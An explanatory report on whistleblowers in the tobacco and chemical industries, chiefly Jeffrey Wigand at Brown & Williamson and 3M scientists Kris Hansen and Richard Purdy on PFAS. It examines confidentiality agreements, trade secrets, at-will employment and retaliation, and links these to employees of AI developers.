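# Tobacco and Chemical Industry Whistleblowers and What Their Legal Protections Achieved

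## How companies keep hazard information secret and how it gets out

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or a danger to someone able to act on it. In the tobacco and chemical industries, the danger mostly came from the product itself, such as the addictiveness of nicotine or the toxicity of a chemical that stays in the body for years. Companies had often studied these hazards well before any outsider did. The employees who knew had often signed confidentiality agreements, which are contracts not to reveal specified information and can last long after the job ends. Some of them spoke anyway and suffered greatly for it, and US legislators have since passed many laws meant to protect whistleblowers. What those laws achieved matters again now because employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have signed similar agreements.

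### Why the company knows first

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) explains why a manufacturer usually knows more about its own hazards than a regulator does. The company may have run its own studies. Even if it hasn't, it learns from running a plant what goes into the product, what contaminants come out, and whether workers get rashes or fish downstream die. It also knows where to take samples if it wants to learn more.

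Secrecy matters much more when nobody can see the harm without instruments than when the harm is obvious, as in a car crash. By Wagner's account, the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military sprayed in wartime, understood that the dioxin in it could damage health when neither the exposed soldiers nor the government buying it knew. Cigarette companies seem to have learned that traces of ammonia made nicotine more potent, which outside researchers had not worked out. Part of the evidence is the testimony of Jeffrey Wigand, the Brown & Williamson whistleblower. Eight months after it began selling the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, A.H. Robins started a two-year study of the device in baboons. One animal in a group of eight died, and three in a group of ten suffered a perforated uterus. The company never gave the results to the medical profession.

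Companies also have an incentive to keep hazards secret, because volunteering bad news is more likely to bring fines and new restrictions than any reward. Wagner predicts that a company will spend as much on obstructing research as it expects to lose from publication. She adds that an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain a study from the company's files, so a company without a specific duty to test may do better not to investigate at all. In such cases, insiders have no secret to disclose. A manufacturer may also know no more than anyone else about some harms, such as the effect of emissions on the global climate.

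Laws in some industries limit what companies can hide from regulators. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must send trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. They found nothing comparable for AI systems that a developer uses only internally. These systems have no customers who might complain and no outside researchers testing them, and the US and European rules that Kwon and Casper examined gave regulators no independent way to learn which systems were in use.

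Few people are in a position to expose a company's hazards. Government inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a plant, and neighbours have no right to enter, but employees are already inside. The best evidence that this access matters comes from finance. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined the reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators did much of the detecting. Investors, auditors and the securities regulator did less, although detecting fraud was more obviously their job. Access to information made a person more likely to expose the fraud. Fraud differs from a toxic hazard, but it would be surprising if outsiders did better with hazards, since missing money tends to show up eventually, while a slow-acting carcinogen may never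 be traced to its maker.

### The legal tools of secrecy

Each of the tools that keep a hazard hidden also has a respectable use, which is why legislators have not simply abolished them.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it. The law protects it so that a company can spend money on research without handing the results to its rivals. Protection requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, a condition that IPWatchdog's *Defending Trade Secrets with Protective Orders* (2020) illustrates with a Texas case. Companies therefore have good reason to make employees sign confidentiality agreements and to freely stamp documents as confidential.

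The economic argument applies poorly to hazard information, though, because, as Wagner observes, a competitor rarely gains anything from learning what a factory does to the local air or water. Companies still claim the protection. A 1992 study found confidential information in more than 90% of the notices that manufacturers must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new toxic substance. When the agency checked the confidentiality claims on health and safety studies, which the statute does not ordinarily let companies keep secret, it found that over a fifth had no merit. Industry representatives conceded that companies overclaim, but argued that the filings exist to inform the regulator, not the public, and that a competitor could piece together a real secret from details that look harmless individually. The second argument has some force for a chemical recipe,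 but much less for a finding that the chemical causes tumours.

A confidentiality agreement can cover more information than trade secret law does, because the parties decide its scope. It protects business plans and customers' data, and lets colleagues talk frankly. It can also bind people who never worked for the company. Wagner describes research contracts under which university scientists and outside laboratories test a product while the manufacturer owns the results and controls what they publish.

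A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secret. Its fair use is to keep two sides from attacking each other after a dispute, typically as part of a settlement or severance deal. But it can also stop a former employee from repeating a safety concern that rests entirely on public facts. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked developers to give up such clauses for criticism about risk and to stop using already-earned pay to enforce silence.

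Lawyer-client privilege lets clients withhold from their opponents confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It exists so that people will tell their lawyers the truth and get sound advice. Companies can use the privilege to hide hazards by routing their scientific work through lawyers. Courts can then apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications used to further a crime or fraud.

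The last tool is a court's protective order, which limits who may see or use material from discovery. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify. The practical case for such orders, according to *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide for federal judges, is that companies produce documents more willingly when the documents will not be made public. The party that wants secrecy must show "good cause", meaning a specific and serious injury, and embarrassment to a business is seldom enough. In large cases, however, judges often sign a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents confidential, subject to challenge later. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objects that companies then mark nearly everything confidential and that lawyers suing the same defendant cannot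 compare what they have received. A protective order cannot forbid a party to repeat what that party learned outside discovery, so a company that wants to stop a former employee from discussing things seen at work has to rely on the contract.

### Employment at will

Most American employees risk their jobs if they disclose a hazard, whether or not they have signed a confidentiality agreement. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) explains that an employer may dismiss someone who has no written contract for a fixed term "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all". Unless a specific exception applies, an employer may therefore lawfully fire an employee for warning about a dangerous product.

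In Pennsylvania, George Geary had sold steel pipe for United States Steel for fourteen years when he came to believe that a new casing for high-pressure use in oil and gas wells was badly tested and dangerous. By his account, his superiors told him to follow directions, and he agreed but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. He said the company re-examined the product and withdrew it, then fired him without notice in July 1967. The company denied that his efforts had led to any withdrawal and offered to prove that it had sold the casing for years without incident. But the court had to assume that Geary's facts were true, because the question was whether they gave him a legal case.

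In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp*, four of the seven judges held that Geary's good intentions did not give him a right to sue over his dismissal. Writing for them, Pomeroy (1974) reasoned that Geary was a salesman with no claim to expertise in safety, that he had gone over his superiors' heads, and that he had most likely been dismissed because he had "made a nuisance of himself". Samuel Roberts replied in dissent that an employee who kept quiet about a defect might have lost his job for that too. Pomeroy did allow that the power to dismiss is especially open to abuse where an employee's work calls for independent, expert judgment about product safety. That describes a toxicologist's work better than a salesman's, but the court did not have to decide what a toxicologist could claim.

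Other courts had already begun to make exceptions. In 1959 a California court ruled for Peter Petermann, whose employer, a union, had told him to lie to a committee of the state legislature. He testified truthfully under subpoena, and the union fired him the next day. The court held that a dismissal could be unlawful if it offended public policy, in this case the policy against perjury. Muhl found that 43 states had adopted some version of this rule by October 2000; Thomson Reuters has more recently counted 42. The versions differ a lot. The Illinois Supreme Court protected a man who had given the police information about a colleague's possible crime, although no statute required him to. Two years later Wisconsin's highest court limited the exception to policies already written into law, and said that it was not enough for an employee's conduct to be praiseworthy or useful to the public.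 New York's highest court refused to create an exception and left the matter to the legislature.

Narrower whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal activity, so they may not help someone who knows of a legal hazard. Regulators have often not yet written a rule against the hazard because they do not know about it. Hilton and colleagues made the same complaint about ordinary whistleblower protections in AI, where many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

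Statutes protect some whistleblowers by forbidding retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm imposed because someone made a disclosure. More than fifty federal statutes include whistleblower protections, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each covers its own subject and has its own burdens of proof and filing deadlines. Government employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but private companies make most of the hazardous products.

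### How the information gets out

Insiders often report first within their organisation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these whistleblowers first reported internally, and at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. The sample probably misses many cases in which internal reporting worked, because people seldom become notable when the company quietly acts on their warning.

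A regulator can order a company to change its product if a statute gives the regulator authority over the hazard. But what the regulator learns may not reach the public. US officials who wrongly release a trade secret face dismissal and up to a year in prison, so they have good reason not to challenge a company's confidentiality claims. Legislatures have less power over a particular product but reach a much larger audience. For example, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders (2024) told a US Senate hearing that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions by itself. If a committee or court subpoenas a witness, the witness can also say that the law compelled the testimony, which makes it easier to defend breaking a promise to stay silent.

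The press reaches the public fastest, but a company can sue the publisher for tortious interference, the civil wrong of inducing someone to break a contract. People can judge leaked documents without trusting the leaker's memory or motives, but the company can demand its property back. Reagan recounts a drug case in which an expert witness, bound by a protective order, arranged for a lawyer in a barely related case to subpoena the manufacturer's documents. The lawyer passed them to the news media. A federal appeals court upheld an order to return the documents and stop spreading them.

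Discovery in a lawsuit can reveal hazard information without a whistleblower. Wagner credits private lawsuits with some of the most important revelations about asbestos, lead and tobacco. But documents that the parties exchange without filing in court are private, and a company that settles can pay extra to have the record sealed or destroyed. Reagan writes that a party is entitled to the other side's relevant information so long as it "knows how to ask for it". A former employee can help by telling the lawyers which study to ask for.

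### Comparing the cases, and the ones nobody hears about

Because these cases differ so much, it helps to ask the same four questions of each: what could the insider disclose, to whom, what did the insider lose by doing so, and what changed as a result? Geary told his superiors at United States Steel that he doubted a product's safety, and he lost his job. He said the product was withdrawn as a result, which the company disputed. The last question is usually the hardest to answer. When a lawsuit, a regulator and a newspaper all addressed the same hazard, it can be impossible to say how much the insider contributed.

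A more serious problem is that researchers can study only the insiders who came forward. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their own sample contains only successful disclosures and leans towards famous ones. Between 57% and 67% of their whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The true rate could be lower, because cases involving a dismissal make better stories, or higher, because people whose employers silenced them early were never recorded. The sample also excludes employees who saw evidence of a hazard but kept quiet because they feared losing their income.

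Surveys can count some of those people, though not very reliably. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, written by Wetherell and Pendell for the polling company Gallup, puts the share of employees who report the unethical conduct they know about at 40%. ECI (2023), a research group on workplace ethics, found 72% in a worldwide survey, and Jaeger notes that 46% of those who reported said they had faced retaliation. The 32-point gap between two surveys on much the same subject suggests that the answer depends heavily on who is asked and how.

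A natural experiment provides an estimate of how much corporate fraud gets caught. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, and its former clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies, suddenly faced new auditors and a suspicious press. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) assumed, with support from earlier research, that these companies had previously been no more dishonest than others. They divided the rate at which old frauds came to light in other companies by the rate among the former Andersen clients. The result is the share of frauds that normally gets caught, or an overestimate of it if the extra scrutiny missed some. Their best estimate was one third, with a range of 24% to 45%. That figure shouldn't be applied to toxic chemicals, but it gives some idea of how much a record built from exposed cases can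 leave out.

The other kinds of evidence help more modestly. Company archives released through lawsuits document hazards that no employee ever spoke about, and they can be used to check the accounts of employees who did. Official investigators can hear both sides and sometimes reject a whistleblower's claim, but lists of notable cases rarely include these rejections. Complaint files include people who lost and got no newspaper coverage, though not people who never filed. Contracts and statutes are the nearest thing to direct evidence about employees who stayed silent, because they cover those employees too.

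## Jeffrey Wigand and Brown and Williamson's confidentiality agreement

Jeffrey Wigand signed four agreements with Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest tobacco company in the United States, and the company later sued him for breaking them. They included an employee agreement, a separate promise of confidentiality and a settlement, according to federal judge Simpson (1996) in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand*. The company argued that all four barred Wigand from discussing anything he had learned through his job. The settlement matters most because he signed it after the company had dismissed him and cut off his family's health benefits.

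### Dismissal and the lifelong agreement

Wigand was a biochemist who had spent nearly twenty years in health care and biotechnology when Brown & Williamson made him its head of research in January 1989. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996), a magazine article based partly on days spent with him, reports that he earned about $300,000 a year and had a staff of 243. He said he had taken the job to develop a safer cigarette.

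Wigand said that Brown and Williamson's lawyers hindered work on safer cigarettes. In his first year, scientists from the parent company's tobacco subsidiaries met in Vancouver and discussed less hazardous products. Wigand said that a staff lawyer, Kendrick Wells, then removed about twelve pages from the minutes. Discussing a safer cigarette implies that a company's other cigarettes are unsafe, and a smoker's lawyer could use that in court. Wells, however, testified that the chief executive had asked Wigand to revise the minutes.

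Wigand's last quarrel with the company was over coumarin, a sweet flavouring it had removed from its cigarettes but still used in a pipe tobacco. In late 1992 he read a government toxicology report that described coumarin as a carcinogen. He said he wanted it removed at once and that Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, refused because sales would suffer. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called Wigand's accounts of their conversations false. Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and the company dismissed Wigand on 24 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reported that the company later said he had been "less than truthful" and abusive to co-workers. His appraisals had been good for three years and poor in the fourth, which is about as consistent with the company's account as with his.

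Several months later, Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, alleging that he had broken his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance package with a colleague. It also stopped his severance pay and health benefits. One of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care. 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996) reported that the company restored the benefits once he had signed a stricter, lifelong agreement. Wigand told Brenner that if the company had left him alone, he "probably would have gone away" and found another job.

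Wigand's promise of confidentiality was for life, but his severance benefits were temporary. Shepard (1996), in *Fighting Back*, wrote that the company had agreed to insure Wigand's family for a year. Wigand told a CBS producer that he couldn't talk about Brown & Williamson until his severance ended in March 1995, and he gave his interview that August. The timing suggests that the benefits did more than the contract to keep him quiet in public.

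### The FDA's insiders

Wigand had started talking in private earlier. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was trying to establish that cigarettes were drug-delivery devices, which would allow it to regulate them. Its commissioner, David Kessler, knew Wigand only by the code name "Research" until he came across the name Jeffrey Wigand in some documents and asked who that was. In *Inside the Tobacco Deal* (Bergman and Docherty, 1998), Kessler describes him as one of the most important people the agency talked to.

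Wigand explained how ammonia compounds made nicotine act faster on the brain. He may also have helped the FDA request the right documents. A person close to the agency told Brenner that tobacco companies often answered a subpoena by delivering tons of documents, but that in this case the FDA could ask for specific ones. It is unclear how secret Wigand's help was. Bergman and Docherty describe it as secret, but 60 Minutes said that he had notified Brown & Williamson before he spoke to government investigators. Wigand said that a caller he could not identify twice threatened his children in April 1994, and that he started carrying a gun.

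At about the same time, the FDA approached Victor DeNoble, who had studied nicotine in rats for Philip Morris. When investigators contacted him in February 1994, he told them that he was bound by a secrecy agreement, according to his later sworn testimony (DeNoble, in *Written Direct*). He still met in March with the staff of Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health, and in early April with Kessler. Waxman publicised the rat study, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied finding nicotine addictive or suppressing the results. The company then released DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele from their agreements, and both men testified to the subcommittee that April. A House member later said in a speech that the company had secretly researched nicotine for more than a decade and that its board had known (Congressional Record, 1995).

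Philip Morris agreed to let DeNoble and Mele speak, while Wigand had to fight in court to do so. The most likely reason is that Waxman had already made DeNoble and Mele's work public and could publicly ask Philip Morris why they should stay silent. Wigand had no such sponsor when he was ready to speak openly, because Waxman's party had lost control of the House in the November 1994 elections.

### The interview that CBS withheld

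Lowell Bergman, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, found Wigand in February 1994 while looking for someone to explain leaked Philip Morris papers about cigarettes less likely to start fires. CBS paid Wigand $12,000 plus expenses for that work. Before Wigand gave an interview about his own former employer in 1995, Bergman gave him a note promising that CBS would not broadcast it without his permission. The network also promised to protect him financially if the company sued him for libel.

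In September 1995 CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned that the network risked a lawsuit for tortious interference because it might have induced Wigand to break his contract. In early November CBS management ordered *60 Minutes* to drop the interview. Bergman had not finished checking Wigand's claims and expected to need another month or two. On 12 November the programme ran a report on the tobacco industry without the interview.

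Truth is a defence to libel, but a company suing for tortious interference does not have to allege that anything false was said. According to a 1995 review of the law in LDRC's *LibelLetter*, a media lawyers' newsletter, the company would have had to show that CBS knew of Wigand's contract and intentionally and improperly caused him to break it. To decide what is improper, courts weigh the defendant's conduct and motive against the interests on each side, including whether the contract hides something that would shock the public conscience. LDRC thought that merely asking a source for information would probably be lawful, but that offering to cover a source's losses from breaking a contract might not be.

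That August, a New York court had dismissed a similar claim by a man who sued a talk show for interviewing his ex-wife, whose separation agreement with him bound her to confidentiality. The judge held that the constitution protected routine newsgathering. LDRC's general counsel told Shepard that no claim of this kind had ever succeeded after publication, though one would expect this view from LDRC, whose members defended news organisations for a living. James Goodale, another press lawyer, argued in the New York Law Journal that a motive to inform the public would weigh heavily in the programme's favour.

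CBS's promise to protect Wigand financially was therefore the weakest point in its position, but the promise reportedly covered only libel, not breach of contract. CBS offered broader protection only after the New York *Daily News* had named him on 17 November, months after the interview was taped, so the later offer can't have induced him to give it.

CBS had other reasons to be nervous. ABC had just settled a libel suit from Philip Morris by apologising and paying about $15 million in legal fees, and CBS itself had paid Brown & Williamson $3 million for libel in 1985. CBS was also about to merge with Westinghouse. Shepard found that Kaden stood to gain nearly $1.2 million from the merger and Brenner close to $5 million. The company that controlled CBS also owned a cigarette maker, Lorillard, which was buying brands from Brown & Williamson. CBS said the merger had played no part in the decision.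 The potential gains are weak evidence that self-interest shaped the legal advice, because a cautious lawyer with nothing to gain could have given the same advice. Brown & Williamson kept the interview off the air without suing CBS or, as far as anyone has reported, threatening to.

### A gag order in Kentucky and a deposition in Mississippi

On 21 November 1995, four days after the *Daily News* story, Brown & Williamson sued Wigand in a state court in Louisville, Kentucky, where he lived, accusing him of theft, fraud, breach of contract and revealing trade secrets. The same day, the judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred him from disclosing confidential information and from testifying in any proceeding without first consulting the company.

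Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and its attorney general, Mike Moore, had subpoenaed Wigand to give a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial). If Wigand obeyed the subpoena without consulting the company, he would violate the Kentucky order's ban on testimony.

The Mississippi judge, William Myers, ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in his state. He let the deposition go ahead but sealed it. Wigand lived in Kentucky, however, where a judge could still jail him for contempt. On 29 November, the day he was due to testify, Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the gag order, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed*. His lawyer, Richard Scruggs, told him that jail was a real possibility and that he could still back out. Wigand arrived very late and testified. Brown & Williamson asked the Kentucky court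 to hold him in contempt.

The sources disagree about what happened next in Kentucky. Simpson wrote that the state's Supreme Court refused to lift the restraining order. *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995), a bulletin from the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, reported that the same court had agreed to hear Wigand's appeal and had suspended a temporary injunction. The two accounts may describe different orders. Brenner, who was with Wigand in late January 1996, described him as still under restraint.

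Wigand also tried to move the case from the Kentucky courts to federal court. He used a law that allows this for federal officers and people acting under them, rather than a whistleblower statute, and argued that subpoenas from two federal grand juries had put him under federal direction. Simpson sent the case back in January 1996. He reasoned that answering a subpoena does not make a witness a government agent, and that in any case the company had sued before the subpoenas arrived, over Wigand's disclosures to the press and in civil suits. In late March a federal judge in Washington allowed Wigand to testify to a grand jury without briefing the company first. The judges in Mississippi and Washington had each protected his testimony in a particular court, but neither had released him from the contract.

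### Publication and the end of the lawsuit

On 26 January 1996 *The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the sealed deposition, in which Wigand accused Sandefur of lying to Congress. Sandefur and six other tobacco executives had testified in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Now that the main allegations were public, CBS broadcast its interview on 4 February, although the correspondent, Mike Wallace, told viewers that a lawsuit was still possible.

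Brown & Williamson did not make CBS a defendant in its case against Wigand, but it subpoenaed the network's unused footage and eight of its employees. A New York trial judge threw out the subpoenas in February, as the Reporters Committee's *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case* (1996) explains. Under the state's shield law, which protected the journalists but not Wigand, a company must show that the material is highly relevant, critical to its claim and unavailable elsewhere. The Appellate Division of the Supreme Court of the State of New York agreed with the trial judge in June. It said in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand* (1996) that the company did not need the footage because the broadcast already gave it "ample proof" that Wigand had broken his agreements.

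Brown and Williamson's suit against Wigand ended only when the industry settled with the attorneys general of 40 states on 20 June 1997. According to the National Whistleblower Center, the settlement required the suit to be dismissed. No court had issued a final ruling on whether a company could enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who revealed a danger to health.

### The company's case against him

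Brown & Williamson had a reasonable argument about the contract. Wigand had signed it, had taken severance pay under it, and had been helping the company's opponents while the payments continued. Some of what he knew was also commercially valuable, because rivals wanted to know how each other's products worked. Wigand himself had tried to reverse-engineer Philip Morris's Marlboro cigarettes for Brown & Williamson. But the agreements covered far more than recipes. Goodale thought that an employer gets little credit for hiding truthful information of public interest that is not a trade secret. An ammonia process could well be a trade secret. The finding that coumarin causes cancer seems less likely to be one, since government researchers had already published it.

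The company also called Wigand a mercenary. It pointed to the $12,000 from CBS and said he had offered himself as an expert witness against it. *60 Minutes* replied that the money was for analysing another company's documents, and that he had refused to discuss Brown & Williamson until more than a year later.

Questions about money Wigand may have received from plaintiffs' lawyers are harder to dismiss. The Clarion-Ledger's *Informant's Testimony Expected* (1999) reported that, before a 1999 trial over second-hand smoke, a lawyer for the company said he wanted to ask about payments to Wigand from Ron Motley, who had questioned Wigand at the Mississippi deposition. The newspaper gave neither the amount nor the date. A payment made after the deposition could not have bought what Wigand said there, though it might have influenced later testimony. Scruggs had a conflict of interest too. He represented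 Wigand without charge and advised him on whether to risk jail, while also leading Mississippi's case, for which he would be paid only if the state won. According to Bergman and Docherty, Scruggs did at least offer Wigand a way out. Overall, leaving the industry made Wigand much poorer. He was teaching high school for $30,000 a year, a tenth of his old salary, and his marriage had collapsed.

The company hired detectives to look into Wigand's past and gave their 500-page dossier to *The Wall Street Journal*. The allegations, which had little bearing on what the company knew about nicotine, ranged from wife-beating to a false claim for $95.20 of dry cleaning. The newspaper found that many of the serious ones rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence", and that the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was false. Some of the allegations had a basis. Wigand admitted to Brenner that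 he had walked out of a shop with a bottle of liquor in his pocket, a charge that was later dropped. His wife cited abuse when she filed for divorce, though he gave a different account of the violence.

The dossier's strongest point was that Wigand had contradicted himself under oath. In an earlier deposition for the Justice Department, he had testified that, as far as he knew, Brown & Williamson had never committed fraud. Wigand said he had been worried about his confidentiality agreement at the time and had followed the company legal department's advice to repeat the company's position. If so, the agreement had distorted the sworn testimony that the company later used to call him a liar.

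### What his testimony changed

The best answer to the attacks on Wigand's character was the thousands of pages of leaked Brown & Williamson papers, which supported him by showing that the company had long known about addiction and disease. But the papers also made the case against the industry less dependent on him. Kessler said he realised the FDA could not turn back when he read the papers, "and only then". Time's *Tobacco Blues* likewise described internal documents as more damning than any single witness.

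Frontline, the documentary series that broadcast Bergman and Docherty's programme, called Wigand's deposition the most important evidence to emerge from within the industry. Bergman was not a neutral judge, since he had brought Wigand to television. But Wigand, unlike papers, could explain the technical language and testify that Sandefur had repeatedly told him the opposite of what he told Congress. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them.

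In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in FDA v. Brown & Williamson. The court held that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco, which insiders' evidence about nicotine could not change. Congress granted that power in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, sixteen years after Wigand's dismissal. His information probably helped the FDA build its original case, but too much else had happened by 2009 to say how much credit he deserves for the law.

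Wigand's case shows that a company could use a sick child's health benefits to obtain a lifelong promise of silence, and that a judge would enforce the promise to the point of restricting sworn testimony. One case can't show how often companies did this or how it usually ended. Wigand was also unusually lucky, because a state attorney general needed his evidence, a rich lawyer represented him for free, and someone else had already leaked papers that supported his account. An employee with the same contract and none of those advantages might well have said nothing.

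It is unclear from the case whether Brown & Williamson's treatment of Wigand frightened others. He predicted that no other whistleblower would come forward from the tobacco industry if the company ruined his credibility. Three former Philip Morris employees came forward in March 1996. But according to *Time*, none of his old colleagues at Brown & Williamson had publicly supported or even contacted him by early that year. They may have been afraid or thought he was wrong.

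## Scientists who disclosed chemical hazards at 3M, DuPont and Syngenta

The best-documented disclosures in the chemical industry concern PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals. For decades 3M and DuPont made or used two of them, PFOS and PFOA, in products such as Scotchgard fabric spray, firefighting foam and Teflon. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which doesn't cover tobacco, requires chemical manufacturers to tell the EPA immediately about any information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Nakayama (2005), the EPA's head of enforcement, explained in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* that the agency depends on these reports to learn of new hazards. Much of the conflict inside 3M was over when a worrying result became reportable and who got to decide.

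### Kris Hansen's blood samples

Kris Hansen had been a chemist at 3M for about a year when her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her in 1997 to check a strange result. An outside laboratory had measured PFOS in the blood of 3M factory workers and had also found what looked like PFOS in the Red Cross blood it used for comparison, which should have been clean. Hansen first told the story publicly in ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024).

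She confirmed that the contaminant was PFOS. Her managers suggested that her equipment was dirty, so she cleaned the laboratory and checked her syringes and test tubes. They also had her repeat the tests at the company that made the machines. She then tested blood from hundreds of people and more than a dozen blood banks, and every sample contained PFOS.

The most convincing evidence was the blood that tested negative. Samples collected before 3M invented PFOS had none, and neither did some samples from rural China, where people rarely used 3M's products. Swedish blood from 1957 and 1971 did contain it. If Hansen's equipment had been adding the chemical, the samples from before its invention should have tested positive too.

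Hansen didn't know that 3M had made the same discovery about twenty years earlier. In the 1970s the academic scientists Donald Taves and Warren Guy had found a fluorinated chemical in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, told Hansen in 1998 that he had identified the chemical as PFOS and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it. Newmark has since said he can't remember any of this, but Hansen's typed notes of the conversation survive.

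3M had also tested PFOS on animals in the late 1970s, but nobody told Hansen about those studies. In one experiment, a daily dose of about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats, and 4.5 milligrams per kilogram a day could kill a monkey within weeks. An ordinary person swallows far less than that. But at a meeting in 1979, an outside toxicologist, Harold Hodge, told 3M to find out whether the chemicals were in people, and warned of "a serious problem" if the levels were high, widespread and slow to fall. The official notes of the meeting left out his warning.

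In early 1999 Hansen presented her findings to 3M's chief executive and other senior managers, who asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed. She recalled that her new boss, Dale Bacon, later told her to run only the experiments a supervisor requested, share the data only with that supervisor, and not ask what the results meant. Bacon told ProPublica that he didn't remember specifics. Hansen moved to the medical devices division and stayed at 3M until October 2022, when the company eliminated her job.

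These instructions seem to have kept Hansen quiet without any threat of a lawsuit. She specialized in detecting chemicals, and she accepted the medical director's assurance that this one was harmless. Her salary also helped support a family of five. When the reporter suggested she might not have wanted to know, she agreed. She looked up the health research only in 2021, after a television comedian covered the subject, and contacted the reporter in January 2023.

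By then the public had known for more than twenty years that people had PFOS in their blood. In May 1998 3M had reported Hansen's central finding to the EPA without telling her. In its notice, the company left out the animal studies from the 1970s and stated that PFOS caused no adverse effects at the levels found in workers. A year later it reported 14 more fluorinated chemicals that her team had found in blood. In May 2000, under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. One executive called the discovery of PFOS in blood banks a "complete surprise".

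Hansen's account is therefore mainly useful for showing how the company kept its secret. It also led the reporter to Johnson, who said he had found PFOS in the general public's blood in the late 1970s. He described himself as a "loyal soldier" who had protected 3M from liability. But he also said he had hired the outside laboratory in the 1990s knowing what it would find, because "it was time". That claim, made 25 years later, reflects well on him and can't be checked. A report he sent to Bacon in 1991, on a method for measuring PFOS in biological fluids, does support his claim that he was studying the chemical long before Hansen was.

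### Richard Purdy's resignation letter

Richard Purdy, an ecotoxicologist at 3M, studied what the company's chemicals did to wildlife. In 1998 he and his colleagues found PFOS in eaglets that had never left the nest. Their parents had fed them fish from remote lakes, so the chemical was evidently spreading through the food chain far from any factory.

In Minnesota Public Radio's *Toxic Traces* (2005), Purdy said he had estimated that seals and killer whales would take in more PFOS than the amount known to affect animals. He wanted 3M to report this to the EPA. 3M's medical director, Larry Zobel, said he couldn't speak to Purdy's case, but that the company reported results only once they were final and validated.

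Purdy emailed his resignation on 28 March 1999 to recipients that included two EPA addresses (Purdy 1999, *Rich Purdy's resignation*). He called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", referring to industrial chemicals notorious for building up in wildlife. By his account, the 3M committee that decided what to report had asked for a validated measurement of PFOS in fish meal before it would reconsider his risk assessment, and three months later nobody had done the analysis. He also complained that the notice of May 1998 had mentioned PFOS in the blood of animals without revealing that some of the animals were eaglets from remote places.

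Purdy's letter was easy to attack for claiming a "greater than 100% probability" of harm to sea mammals, which is impossible. He probably meant that the animals' estimated exposure exceeded the harmful level, as he later explained on the radio. The estimate also relied on preliminary data, so 3M had some reason to want a better measurement. It had much less reason to leave the measurement undone for three months, since companies must by law report information that reasonably supports a conclusion of risk, even if it falls short of proof.

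Purdy also said that 3M told staff not to write down their concerns, because an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain them, and had them stamp whatever they did write as "attorney-client privilege". Zobel remembered briefly having such a stamp and thought it had made little difference. A stamp can't make a scientist's memo privileged if the memo has nothing to do with legal advice, but it could still discourage employees from writing one. Purdy complained in his letter that the ban on writing had stifled discussion of the science and the ethics.

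3M did not fire him. It asked him to stay, and he returned within weeks, against his wife's wishes. FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he ‘agonized’ over PFAS chemicals in video deposition* quotes testimony from 3M staff that his departure had surprised them and that his expectations were "greater than we could deliver". He left for good in February 2000, after 19 years, and took up breeding draft horses. To claim that 3M had forced him out, he would have had to file a complaint under the Toxic Substances Control Act within thirty days.

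Purdy does not seem to have thought of himself as a victim. He compared 3M to a driver who runs a stop sign and then stops, horrified, and DuPont to a driver who hits someone and keeps going.

### What 3M said the science supported

3M mainly argued that its factory workers were healthy. Zobel said in 2005 that workers who handled the chemicals had 60 to 1,000 times as much of them in their blood as the general public, and that the company had been unable to attribute any illness to the chemicals. He argued that the much lower levels in other people were therefore unlikely to hurt them.

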